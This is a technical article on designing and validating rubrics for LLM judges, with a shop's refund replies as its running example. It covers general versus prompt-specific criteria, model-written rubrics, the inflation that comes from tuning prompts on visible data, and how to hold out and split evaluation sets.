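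Coding benchmarks have had a more serious version of this problem. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real software issue and runs automated tests on the model's fix. The research organization Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI concluded in February that the benchmark was no longer useful, partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. This can happen if a test calls a function by a name that the original programmers chose but the issue never mentions. The kettle criterion has the same fault because it fails a reply that asks whether the switch stays down, a question that might identify the problem just as well. "The reply asks a question that separates a faulty switch from a faulty heating element" would be specific to the kettle without requiring a particular question.

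### When a model writes the rubric

Few organizations can pay physicians to write 11 criteria for every prompt, so language models usually write them instead. Using these criteria can give worse results than using no rubric.

In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had a model write a rubric for each prompt and then use it to choose the better of two answers. They tested this on JudgeBench and on PPE, a collection of human preferences from a public chatbot site. In one condition, the model saw only the prompt while writing the rubric, and in another it also saw eight sample answers.

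| Judge and benchmark | No rubric | Rubric from the prompt alone | Rubric from the prompt and sample answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6% | 42.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1% | 55.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 57.4% | 41.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 66.9% | 56.7% | 65.9% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points. Adding sample answers recovered most of the loss, but the rubrics beat the unaided judge in only one of the four cases. Two of the accuracies are below the 50% expected from guessing. Ties may explain part of this, since a rubric can't separate two answers that both meet it in full.

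Shen and colleagues got better results by editing the rubrics. If more than two of the eight sample answers met a criterion, they had the model split it into narrower ones. They dropped duplicates and any criterion that favored a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and gave less weight to correlated criteria. The average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to about 20, and GPT-4o reached 73.3% on JudgeBench. This editing requires several answers to the same prompt, which an evaluator usually has or can generate.

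*RubricRAG* prints a flawed rubric that Qwen3-14B wrote for the woman at the health post. All ten criteria describe good behavior, but only five carry positive points, which total 17. The other five, such as "Does not downplay the urgency of complications," carry negative points that also total 17, so a response that meets all ten criteria scores zero. The model seems to have attached the penalty for doing something dangerous to a description of avoiding it. This mistake may be why rubrics written in this way gave the physicians' answers an average score slightly below zero. Someone skimming the rubric could easily miss it because each line looks sensible.

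Extra criteria can make a rubric's scores less accurate even when each criterion is reasonable. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric with one criterion for correctness and two for style. A wrong answer that met both style criteria scored higher than the correct answer, "Canberra," which met neither.

When Deng and colleagues tested a judge on RubricBench, a benchmark with human-written criteria for varied tasks, who wrote the criteria mattered far more than whether they were prompt-specific. Without a rubric, the judge picked the answer people preferred 47.0% of the time. Prompt-specific rubrics made almost no difference when a model wrote them from the prompt alone (47.1%), but they raised the judge's accuracy to 75.1% when humans wrote them for the same prompts.

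### How often does a general criterion apply?

A general rubric saves the work of writing criteria for each prompt, but some of its criteria will not apply to a given prompt. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) used three measures to assess this problem in six methods that generate general rubrics automatically. Five of the methods, including the paper's own, derive criteria that would explain people's recorded preferences between pairs of answers. The sixth, AgentEval, derives criteria from a description of the task.

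*Applicability* is the average share of a rubric's criteria that apply to a prompt, judging from the prompt alone. For a rubric R and a set of prompts D, it is

App(R, D) = average over prompts in D of (criteria in R that apply ÷ all criteria in R)

All three of the shop's criteria apply to refund questions, so applicability is 100%. For warranty questions it is 67%, because the criterion about the money does not apply.

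*Specificity to source* is a rubric's applicability on the kind of prompts it came from, minus its applicability on prompts from elsewhere. For the shop, it is 100 − 67 = 33 percentage points.

*Effective dimensionality* is the number of separate things that the criteria measure. If two criteria always rise and fall together, they add little more than one would. The calculation starts from the covariance matrix of the criterion scores, which records how they vary together. The eigenvalues of that matrix divide the total variation among independent directions. If pᵢ is the share of the variation in direction i, then

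effective dimensionality = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Three criteria with equal shares of the variation count as 3. If one direction has 80% of the variation and the other two have 10% each, the three criteria count as about 1.9.

The table gives these measures for UltraFeedback, one of four preference datasets in the study. The last column is the share of new pairs on which a judge using the rubric chose the answer people preferred, averaged over all four datasets, three judges and two ways of presenting the rubric. Each rubric came from 1,000 pairs, and the main test used 3,000 others from the same dataset.

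| Method | Criteria | Applicability | Specificity (points) | Effective dimensionality | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 4 | 82% | −6 | 3 | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 9 | 75% | +1 | 7 | 68.1% |
| Inverse CAI | 4 | 63% | −5 | 4 | 67.5% |
| PReMISE | 20 | 58% | +8 | 15 | 65.0% |
| AutoRule | 25 | 40% | +4 | 18 | 68.2% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 3% | +2 | 10 | 68.7% |

Judges using Auto-Rubric's 20 criteria were the most accurate, even though the rubric's applicability was only 3%. At that rate, an average of 0.6 criteria apply to each prompt, so at least 40% of the prompts have no applicable criterion.

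The likely explanation is that the judge doesn't depend on the rubric. It reads both answers and has to choose one, which a capable model can often do without any criteria. In one of the two formats, it simply read the whole list and named a winner. The other figures support this explanation. Excluding PReMISE, applicability ranges from 3% to 82%, while accuracy stays between 67.5% and 68.7%. If accuracy depended mainly on the criteria, such different rubrics should have produced a wider spread. The applicability figures come from one dataset and the accuracies from four, so the two columns are also less comparable than they appear in the table.

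A judge's accuracy with a rubric is poor evidence about the rubric unless the same judge's accuracy without one is also given. Roy and colleagues mention one such comparison, in which their smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, did worse with even an improved rubric than with no rubric. The improved rubric comes from a second version of their method, which keeps only the criteria on which the preferred answers usually score higher. This removes criteria such as length, which distinguish many pairs of answers but don't point reliably to the better one. The change raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, but applicability fell from 58% to 34%.

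AgentEval and Inverse CAI have negative specificities because each produced four broad criteria that suit almost any request, and the comparison dataset happened to contain slightly more prompts that they suit. Roy and colleagues count this breadth as a weakness because they want a rubric to explain what is distinctive about one set of preferences, but it might be an advantage to someone who needs a rubric for new kinds of prompt. PReMISE's criteria, which have the highest specificity in the table, apply less often when the prompts change.

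High applicability still isn't validity. The no-questions criterion applies to every question a customer could ask, so this measure would not flag it.

### Combining the two

The easiest way to combine the two is to attach a condition to each general criterion. The manager's criterion would read: "If the customer is returning an item within thirty days, the reply doesn't ask what is wrong with it." That fixes the kettle problem, but only if the manager has thought of warranty questions.

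*Feedback-to-Rubrics* automates something similar. A language model condenses experts' margin comments on documents into one shared rubric. Each criterion comes with a description of when it applies, its boundaries with neighboring criteria, and examples. To test the rubric, a model uses it to predict what the expert would say about a passage in a new document, and records which criteria it used. If the prediction doesn't match the expert's real comment, this record shows which criterion to revise.

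On documents kept out of this process, the predictions scored 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first version and 4.93 after refinement. Showing the model three similar past comments instead gave 3.97, so the shared criteria carried over better than the individual comments did. But much of the gain comes from artificial tasks, in which a model generated the comments from an existing rubric. The score rose from 1.18 to 7.43 on cybersecurity documents with generated comments, and from 3.00 to 3.42 and 7.98 to 8.71 on the two sets of real comments. Real reviewers may not follow any rubric closely enough for a model to recover it.

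*Health-SCORE* keeps the criteria general and chooses among them for each prompt. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues grouped physicians' criteria from one HealthBench theme, tasks that involve health data, when they required the same thing in different settings. For example, a criterion about preserving a patient's details and another about not inventing lab results both went into a principle about staying faithful to the evidence. Software made the first grouping and experts corrected it, which left 29 shared criteria. For each new prompt, a language model rates the relevance of each criterion, and only the most relevant ones count.

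Selecting criteria for each prompt clearly helps when a model uses them as advice while writing an answer. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues graded these answers with the physicians' original rubrics. On health data tasks, GPT-5 scored 0.60 with selected criteria and 0.49 with all 29. On CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark with its own kinds of criteria, it scored 0.57 and 0.49. This is only indirect evidence about grading, because they didn't test the 29 criteria as a replacement for the physicians' rubrics. The selector also makes errors. It matched the human rubrics 83% of the time, and when it leaves out a criterion that matters, the judge won't look for that problem.

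A third method is to have a model write new criteria for each prompt, using old ones as examples. Dhole and Agichtein's RubricRAG finds similar past questions and shows the model their human-written rubrics. When HealthBench answers were scored with the model's rubrics and with the physicians' rubrics, this raised the rank correlation between the two sets of scores from 0.43 to 0.55. The model also wrote more criteria that repeat one another.

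Deng and colleagues point out that similar questions don't always need similar checks. Their example is a request for a hotel for two nights at no more than $300 in total, including taxes and fees. The most similar past request asks for a hotel at $300 a night, so its rubric has the wrong limit for the new request, and it doesn't mention fees. The rubric for a restaurant booking has a more useful criterion, that the total must include the service charge.

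The RubricDuo system stores each past criterion under both its original question and the requirement it expresses, such as "budget compliance". For a new prompt, the model selects the relevant requirements and drafts a rubric using similar past cases. Then, for each criterion in the draft, it looks up past criteria that express the same requirement and adapts those that fit.

On 230 RubricBench prompts held out for testing, RubricDuo raised the judge's accuracy from 47.1% to 53.3%, closing 22% of the gap to human-written rubrics. Revising the draft added about 3 points. The filing system seems to have contributed less. With an ordinary search in its place and the same drafting and revising, accuracy was 53.0%, and the 0.3-point difference is well within the variation between runs.

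The benefit also shrank when a stronger model, Qwen3.8-flash, wrote the rubrics. It reached 54.9% from the prompt alone and 55.9% with RubricDuo. Past rubrics may mostly supply criteria that a weaker model misses. Both figures are well below the 75.1% that human rubrics achieved, so experts still know something about these prompts that the model can't get from the prompt or from past cases.

Past rubrics are more helpful for writing new ones if they come from the same field. On HealthBench questions, the rubrics RubricDuo wrote using past HealthBench rubrics ranked the good answer higher in 52.0% of pairs, compared with 47.9% when it used RubricBench's general rubrics. Rubrics that a model wrote from the prompt alone did so in about 40% of pairs.

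### Which to use

The expert time needed for prompt-specific criteria often decides the choice. If each prompt needs 11 criteria and an expert spends two minutes on each criterion, 200 prompts take 73 hours. That is reasonable for a test set that a company will use for a year, but not feasible for live customer messages. The choice also depends on how varied the prompts are, since general criteria are safest when prompts are similar. A few shared criteria are worth keeping in any rubric, as in HealthBench, because people can check them on many prompts. If a model writes any of the criteria, the first step is to test whether the judge does better with them than without them.

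| Use | Variety of prompts | Cost of the criteria | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing models on a fixed test set | High; each prompt depends on its own facts | High; expert time for every prompt | Prompt-specific criteria written by experts, plus a few shared ones |
| Grading live replies of one kind, such as refunds | Low | Low; one short rubric | General criteria |
| Grading live replies of several known kinds | Moderate | Low to moderate; one rubric with conditions for each kind | General criteria that state when they apply |
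| Grading live replies to unpredictable requests | High | Moderate; a stock of expert rubrics and extra model calls for every prompt | Model-written criteria based on expert rubrics from the same field, if they beat the judge without a rubric |
| Enforcing a rule without exceptions, such as the shop's written policy | Any | Low; one criterion | A general criterion, whatever else the rubric contains |

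## How tuning on visible prompts inflates measured agreement

Suppose the support manager has 50 refund replies that the staff have already graded pass or fail. With the first draft of the rubric, the judge gives the same grade as the staff on 40 of them. The manager rewords a criterion and runs the judge again, which takes a minute and costs almost nothing. After 20 versions, the manager has one with which the judge matches the staff on 45 of the 50 replies. The manager keeps that version and reports 90% agreement.

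A judge's prompt can overfit to these replies even though nobody trained the judge on them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains how this happens when researchers use language models to label texts. The model stays the same, but the researcher compares several prompts on the same labeled data and keeps the one with the highest score. This favors prompts that scored well partly by chance, so the winning score is too high on average.

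The manager's 90% could be too high for this reason even if every edit was sensible. The edits may also have fitted the rubric to details of the 50 replies that other replies don't share.

### Choosing the best of 20 versions

Assume that all 20 versions are equally good, and that each would agree with the staff on 80% of refund replies in the long run. On any particular 50 replies, a version will do somewhat better or worse than that by luck. The standard error measures the typical size of this luck:

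√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points

The manager reports only the highest of the 20 scores. The highest of 20 independent values from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The winning version's score should therefore be about 10.6 points too high, so a rubric with a true agreement of 80% would appear to have 90.6%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

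The normal distribution is only an approximation here, because agreement can't go above 100%. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 9.9 points instead of 10.6. The approximation gets worse as agreement nears 100%. For 20 versions with a true agreement of 95%, it puts the winner at 100.8%, while the exact figure is 99.6%.

Independence is a much less realistic assumption. Versions of one rubric share most of their wording, so the judge tends to make the same mistakes with all of them. If the 50 replies happen to be easy, every version benefits, which doesn't help any of them win. This shared luck makes the reported figure less certain but averages out to zero. Only the luck that differs between versions inflates the winner's score. If the versions' errors have a correlation of r,

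expected excess ≈ 1.87 × standard error × √(1 − r)

For r = 0.8, the excess is 4.7 points. The manager can estimate r by counting how often two versions give different verdicts. Two versions that each have 80% agreement would differ on about 16 of the 50 replies if they were independent, and on about 3 if r = 0.8.

The table gives the expected excess in percentage points, again for versions with a true agreement of 80%.

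| Versions compared | 50 replies, independent errors | 50 replies, r = 0.8 | 200 replies, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 14.2 | 6.3 | 3.2 |

Trying 100 versions instead of 20 adds less than 2 points when the versions are similar. Grading four times as many replies halves the excess.

Real versions are rarely all equally good, and then part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the genuine share:

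h² = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, and e is the standard deviation of the luck they don't share. In the manager's case, e is about 2.5 points (5.7 × √0.2). If the versions' true agreement also varies by about 2.5 points around 80%, then on average half of the winner's lead over that 80% is real. Its measured agreement would average 86.6% and its true agreement 83.3%. The manager was right to choose it, but the reported figure is about 3 points too high.

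Sometimes much less than half of a measured gain is real. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting banking requests, and scored every rewrite on a large separate set. When they used 16 items to choose the best rewrite, only 1% to 51% of its measured lead over the other candidates was real, depending on the model and task.

Even a small excess can change a decision. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 language models on math and law questions. They compared the best prompt's score with a reference score that weighted the prompts on one set of questions and scored them on another. The best prompt's score was higher by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the search method. With random search on math questions, relying on that score gave the wrong answer, or a tie, on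 whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 23 of 44 cases. Some of the gap may be a real advantage of the best prompt, since the reference averages over several prompts.

### Fifty replies to ten questions

These calculations count every reply as separate evidence. But the manager may have had the model answer only ten customer questions, five times each. If the rubric confuses the judge about a customer who paid partly with a gift card, the judge will probably misgrade several of the five replies to that customer.

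Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n is the number of replies, m the number per question, and ρ the correlation between errors on the same question, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, the 50 replies are equivalent to 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 23, independent ones. The standard error rises from 5.7 to 8.4 points, and the excess for 20 similar versions rises from 4.7 to about 7. This assumes that the chance errors that differ between versions also cluster by question, which is plausible because rewording a criterion often changes how the judge reads every reply to a given question.

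Generating more replies to the same ten questions doesn't help much. At this correlation, even a thousand replies to each question would together provide only as much information as about 33 independent replies, fewer than the 50 from single replies to 50 different questions.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, had nine models turn structured facts into sentences in four languages, so the same facts produced many outputs. To calculate confidence intervals, they repeatedly resampled their data, keeping all outputs from the same facts together. Resampling outputs individually would have made the results look more certain than they were.

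### Criteria that contain the answers

Lucky selection makes a rubric look better than it is without damaging it. Edits that copy something from the visible replies can also make the rubric worse on other prompts. Such edits could get into the shop's rubric in several ways.

| Source of the edit | Before | After | Problem elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to one question | The reply states the refund that the policy allows. | The reply states the refund that the policy allows, which is the price without the delivery charge. | This customer had changed her mind. For a faulty item, the shop refunds delivery too, so correct replies now fail. |
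| A threshold that suits the visible replies | The reply is short enough to read quickly. | The reply has at most 120 words. | A good reply about sending back a large oven needs 160 words. |
| An example from the graded replies | The reply says when the money will arrive. | The reply says when the money will arrive. "Your refund will arrive shortly" fails. | The judge now has the answer for that reply, but may still pass "You'll see the money soon." |

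The delivery clause probably looked like a clarification. The judge had passed a reply with the wrong amount, and the manager explained what the right amount was. The explanation is correct for the customer who asked, and if all the other customers had also changed their minds, nothing in the visible replies would contradict it.

There is little evidence for the word limit, though it looks more objective than the original wording. Suppose the longest reply the staff passed has 118 words, and the shortest one they failed for being too long has 131. Any limit from 118 to 130 would then match their grades, so the 50 replies can't show which limit is best. They also can't show whether the staff objected to length or to the padding in those replies.

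Examples often help the judge, and the "shortly" example may well improve its grading of other vague replies. But measuring agreement on the same replies that supplied the examples inflates the result. Suppose the judge got 10 of the 50 replies wrong, and the manager copies five of those into the judge's instructions along with the staff's grades. The judge will now almost certainly grade those five correctly, so agreement rises from 80% to 90% even if the judge is no better at grading any other reply.

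Leaving the five replies out of the count doesn't solve the problem. The judge would still be right on 40 of the remaining 45, or 89%, because the manager removed half of its mistakes. Leaving examples out is safe only if the choice of examples had nothing to do with the judge's mistakes. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) met this condition in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They added essays with high, medium and low human scores to rubrics as examples and excluded those essays from the analysis.

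Taking the examples from one set of cases and measuring agreement on another is better still, although chance can greatly affect the result when the sets are small. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge whose examples came from 20 graded samples. On ten other samples, its alignment with human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. On completeness, the improvement was a drop from seven disagreements to five.

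Software that automatically rewrites prompts makes similar edits. *TextReg* (2026) notes that prompts often grow longer during optimization and collect narrow instructions that suit particular training samples. Such a prompt can do well on held-out samples from the same source while getting worse on related tasks. The delivery clause could have the same problem. If the held-out questions also come from customers who changed their minds, agreement will stay high until the questions include returns of broken products.

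*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of this kind in a judge that scored online shops' chatbots for bias, toxicity and personalization. In one method, a stronger model read graded conversations and wrote 12 new rubrics. The system tried these and the current rubric on a small batch, kept the best, and repeated the process six times over a stream of 500 messages. Partway through, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores in the stream.

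In one version of this test, the judge's typical error was 58% lower than with the original prompt just before the change, but 12% higher just after it. Lucky selection can't explain the earlier improvement, because the system had not yet used those messages for tuning. The rubric had apparently picked up something about the stream that stopped being true, perhaps which scores were common. Kleinkop and colleagues say the result is consistent with such specialization, but they haven't shown that overfitting caused it. Methods that only chose examples for the judge gained less before the change and lost less when it came. By the end of the stream, after two more rounds of tuning, the rewritten rubric was ahead of the original again, by 25%.

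### Checking the held-out set after every revision

A careful manager might set aside another 50 graded replies, check each revision on them, and undo it if agreement falls. The manager never reads these replies, so their wording can't leak into the rubric. But each check still shows whether a revision suits those 50 replies, and the manager uses that result to decide whether to keep the revision.

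Suppose each edit changes two of the 50 held-out verdicts, and each change is as likely to correct a mistake as to introduce one. Such edits don't improve agreement on average, but a quarter of them will correct two mistakes and raise it by 4 points, and the manager keeps only those. After ten edits, agreement on the held-out replies will have risen from 80% to about 90%, while agreement on new replies is still 80%. The lucky gains add up because the manager checks after every revision. Testing the ten edits separately and keeping only the best one would have raised held-out agreement by at most 4 points.

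Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied the general form of this problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They warn that analysts can easily overfit a held-out set when they reuse it adaptively, letting earlier results influence what they try next. Their solution gives the analyst access to the held-out data only through a program, which compares the scores on the visible and held-out data. If the two scores are close, the program returns only the visible score, which the analyst already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The idea comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics while limiting what they reveal about any individual.

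This method allows many checks, as long as few of them expose overfitting. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of overfitted guesses it can handle grows with the square of the size of the held-out set. But it is of little use with 50 replies. Each reply then accounts for 2 percentage points of agreement, so noise that hides the effect of a single reply will also hide most of the improvements a rubric writer hopes to find.

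*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a similar safeguard for machine learning competitions, where teams can submit repeatedly and see their scores on a leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so a failed attempt reveals very little. The manager could do the same by having a colleague run the checks and report only clear improvements.

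The mathematical guarantee again requires far more data than most rubric writers have. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases needed to keep the error within ε grows as 1/ε³. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, keeping the error within 5 points takes 8,000 cases, and 50 cases guarantee only that the error is within about 27 points.

Hu and Tang measured how much scores inflate without such safeguards. In each of up to 20 rounds in their main experiments, a model wrote four new versions of its instruction and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of items. In the later rounds, the score had become inflated since the start by 13.6 points with a set of 16 items, 7.2 points with 64, and 1.7 points with 256. These were instructions for doing a task, but a team that tunes a judge selects its rubric in the same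 way.

The measured gains from later changes were less inflated than those from the first ones. Hu and Tang suggest that luck has already raised the current instruction's score, so a rewrite needs even more luck to beat it. Someone who edits a rubric one criterion at a time may not be protected this way, because each new version keeps most of the previous version's luck.

Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a popular program that evolves prompts by having a model reflect on their failures. With 16 validation items, GEPA's own score on the banking task rose 18.8 points, while the real gain was 1.2. When it started from an already good prompt, its score rose 25 points on each of two tasks, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) reports a similar pattern for another search method, whose development score on a reasoning task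 rose from 0.40 to 0.80 while test scores leveled off.

Stricter rules for accepting a change did not help in Hu and Tang's experiments. When a rewrite had to be better by a statistically significant margin, the models missed most of the available gain on one task. It worked better to let the search run and then score the first and last instructions on 64 items the search had not used. This removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

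*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how language models favor countries in political conflicts, also used its held-out data only once. The researchers used 20 pairs of responses to revise their judge's prompt in at most two rounds, then froze it and scored the other 179 pairs.

### Why image benchmarks held up

Researchers in image recognition tuned their models on the same public test sets for about a decade, which in theory should have caused severe overfitting. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested this by closely following the original procedures to build new test sets for two benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Models were less accurate on the new images, but every point of improvement on the old test set came with more than one point on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy.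 The study concludes that the drop occurred because the new images were slightly harder, not because of test-set reuse. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) had already found no harm from tuning on the CIFAR-10 test set.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) explains that this is partly because image models tend to make the same mistakes. The same effect reduced the manager's excess from 10.6 to 4.7 points, so rubric writers benefit from it too.

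Rubric writers don't have the large test sets that limit overfitting in image classification. Researchers usually test ImageNet models on 50,000 images, where an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of only 0.18 points. Even if they picked the best scorer from a million equally good, independent models, its score would overstate its accuracy by less than one point. For 80% agreement on 50 replies, the standard error is about 32 times as large. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) likewise describes overfitting as a particular problem when prompt writers have few labeled examples.

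Image researchers also train on separate images and use the test set mainly to get a score. Rubric writers often have only one small set, and they write criteria about what they find when they read it closely. The image benchmarks are good evidence that people can compare many models on a large test set without much harm, but they provide no evidence about a delivery clause that someone wrote after reading the test cases.

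### How far real edits move agreement

An excess of 5 or 7 points would matter less if good edits typically raised agreement by 30 points. Huynh and colleagues measured the effect of rubric changes, using school essays that trained people had scored. They report Kendall's τ, which compares how two graders order every pair of essays. It is 1 if the graders always agree on which essay is better, 0 if their orderings are unrelated, and −1 if they always disagree.

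Adding background information and three example essays to the rubric raised τ between GPT-4o and the human graders by 0.01 to 0.11 on all 13 criteria. For Llama 3.1 70B, the same additions changed τ by only −0.04 to +0.02. These comparisons used many essays and a few fixed versions of each rubric, so choosing a version that scored well by chance should have had little effect on the results.

Such gains would be hard to detect with 50 essays. At a τ of about 0.5, the standard error would be roughly 0.07. Choosing the best of 20 similar versions (again with r = 0.8) would add about 0.06 to the measured τ by luck, which is more than many of the real improvements.

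Gains can be larger when the grading procedure has a clear flaw. Huynh and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about whether a response followed its instructions. When it answered all the questions together, it said yes far too often, and τ was only 0.17. Asking each question separately raised τ to 0.46, and adding examples after that produced almost no further gain.

Some plausible rubric edits don't bring a judge's ratings closer to people's. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which several judges disagreed most. This raised agreement among the judges more than rewriting arbitrary parts did, but agreement with expert ratings changed by −0.007 in τ, with a confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021. They chose the edits without using human ratings, so selection didn't inflate this result.

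Kochelka and colleagues report agreement on both the tuning data and held-out data, which few studies of judge tuning do. They graded 540 outputs for faithfulness to the source facts and repeatedly revised the judge's prompt to bring DeepSeek V4 Pro's grades closer to their own. They then froze the prompt, graded 108 more outputs, and also tried the prompt with other judges. The table shows weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

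| Judge | Tuning sample | Held-out sample |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Only DeepSeek, the judge used for tuning, did much worse on the held-out outputs. Those outputs can't have been much harder in general, because the other judges did about as well as before. The prompt probably didn't contain answers to the tuning cases either, since that should have helped every judge on the tuning sample. Most likely, the revisions corrected DeepSeek's particular mistakes on those 540 outputs without improving how it graded other outputs. Chance may also have contributed, since the share of exact matches fell from 55% to 48%, which is only about 1.3 standard errors with 108 held-out outputs.

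The choice of Kimi K3 as the main judge changed the answer to the study's actual question, whether models are less faithful to facts they have reason to disbelieve. On a five-point scale, Kimi K3 scored outputs based on false facts 0.05 points lower than outputs based on true ones, while DeepSeek scored them 0.18 points lower.

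## Holding out prompts and reading the gap

Kochelka and colleagues discovered DeepSeek's problem because they had kept 108 outputs out of the tuning. To do the same with customer questions, the support manager needs two sets, separate from the visible prompts, that nobody reads until the rubric is final. The *held-out prompts* are refund questions from the same months as the visible ones. The other set comes from a different source, such as the warranty inbox.

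### Keep each question on one side of the split

Suppose the shop's model answers 80 refund questions five times each, and the manager shuffles the 400 replies and sets half of them aside. About 94% of the questions will then have replies in both halves. If the manager reads a reply to the customer who changed her mind and adds the clause about delivery charges to the rubric, agreement will also rise on the held-out replies to that customer. The manager should therefore split the set by question, so that all the replies to a question stay in the same half.

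*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which trains small classifiers to predict whether a model's answers are correct, reports that a random split inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model. Each question had several rows of data, and the split put some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of how to detect made-up answers, measured the effect on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. It scored detectors by their chance of ranking a random pair of answers, one good and one bad, in the right order. A small neural network scored 0.81 when the researchers split the questions at random, but 0.63 when they kept all the questions about a scientist on the same side of the split. A different detector fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, so the size of the drop depends on how much a method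 can learn about particular cases. The delivery clause shows that a rubric can also be fitted to particular cases, though it is too short to fit many.

Different questions can also be too similar to put on opposite sides of the split, such as "Where's my money?" and "When will I get my refund?" *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between what a model remembers and what its tools return, grouped its 605 questions before splitting them. Software looked for questions that differed only in a name, and for questions whose answer was the subject of another question. Two people then settled the 58 unclear cases. 412 of the questions shared a group with at least one other.

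*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) applies the same rule to rubric writing. It groups its tests of AI tutors into families, each with nine variants of one scenario. The researchers put 18 families per subject in a development set, where they could refine the rubric, and kept 42 for the reported results.

Grouping can make the test harder than real use. If half of next month's customers ask when their money will arrive, the rubric will mostly be applied to questions like those it was revised on, and a grouped split will underestimate its agreement. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, lists splitting by date as another option. The shop could revise the rubric on questions from March and April and hold out those from May. That gives a realistic forecast of agreement in June, while a grouped split shows how well the rubric works on questions unlike those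 used to revise it. I'd use the grouped split to look for overfitting, because repeated questions can hide it.

### Freeze the rubric, then grade without the judge's verdicts

When the rubric is final, the manager saves it with the judge's instructions, model version and settings. The staff grade the held-out replies only after this. Han and Kim followed a strict version of this procedure. They split their data by news article or conversation, with a fifth for development and the rest for evaluation. They recorded the rubrics, judge settings and sample in a sealed file before extracting the human labels for the evaluation part.

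They had also fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance, including nine planned comparisons. In one of these, on HealthBench, the clarified rubric lowered agreement with physicians by 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop would have been statistically significant on its own, but it was not significant after they corrected for making nine comparisons.

The staff shouldn't see the judge's verdicts while they grade. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) paid online workers to label 200 quotes from community conversations about health and vaccines. They compared GPT-4's labels with the majority label from five workers, using F1, a measure of overlap that is 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against workers who had no help and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions. Telling the workers that the suggestions came from an AI made little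 difference.

In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its output. If the shop's staff saw the verdicts only on the held-out replies, agreement on those replies could rise enough to hide any overfitting.

The manager should also decide in advance how many times to check the held-out set, since repeated checks make it a weaker test of unseen prompts. One check is simplest. If the manager resumes revising after a disappointing result, those prompts become visible prompts, and the next check needs new ones.

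### How many prompts to hold out

If agreement is p on n independent prompts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% agreement on pass-or-fail grades, the 95% confidence interval is about 8 points either way with 100 prompts and about 25 points either way with 10. The held-out set in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* has 10 samples.

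Comparing two sets takes more prompts, because chance affects both figures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

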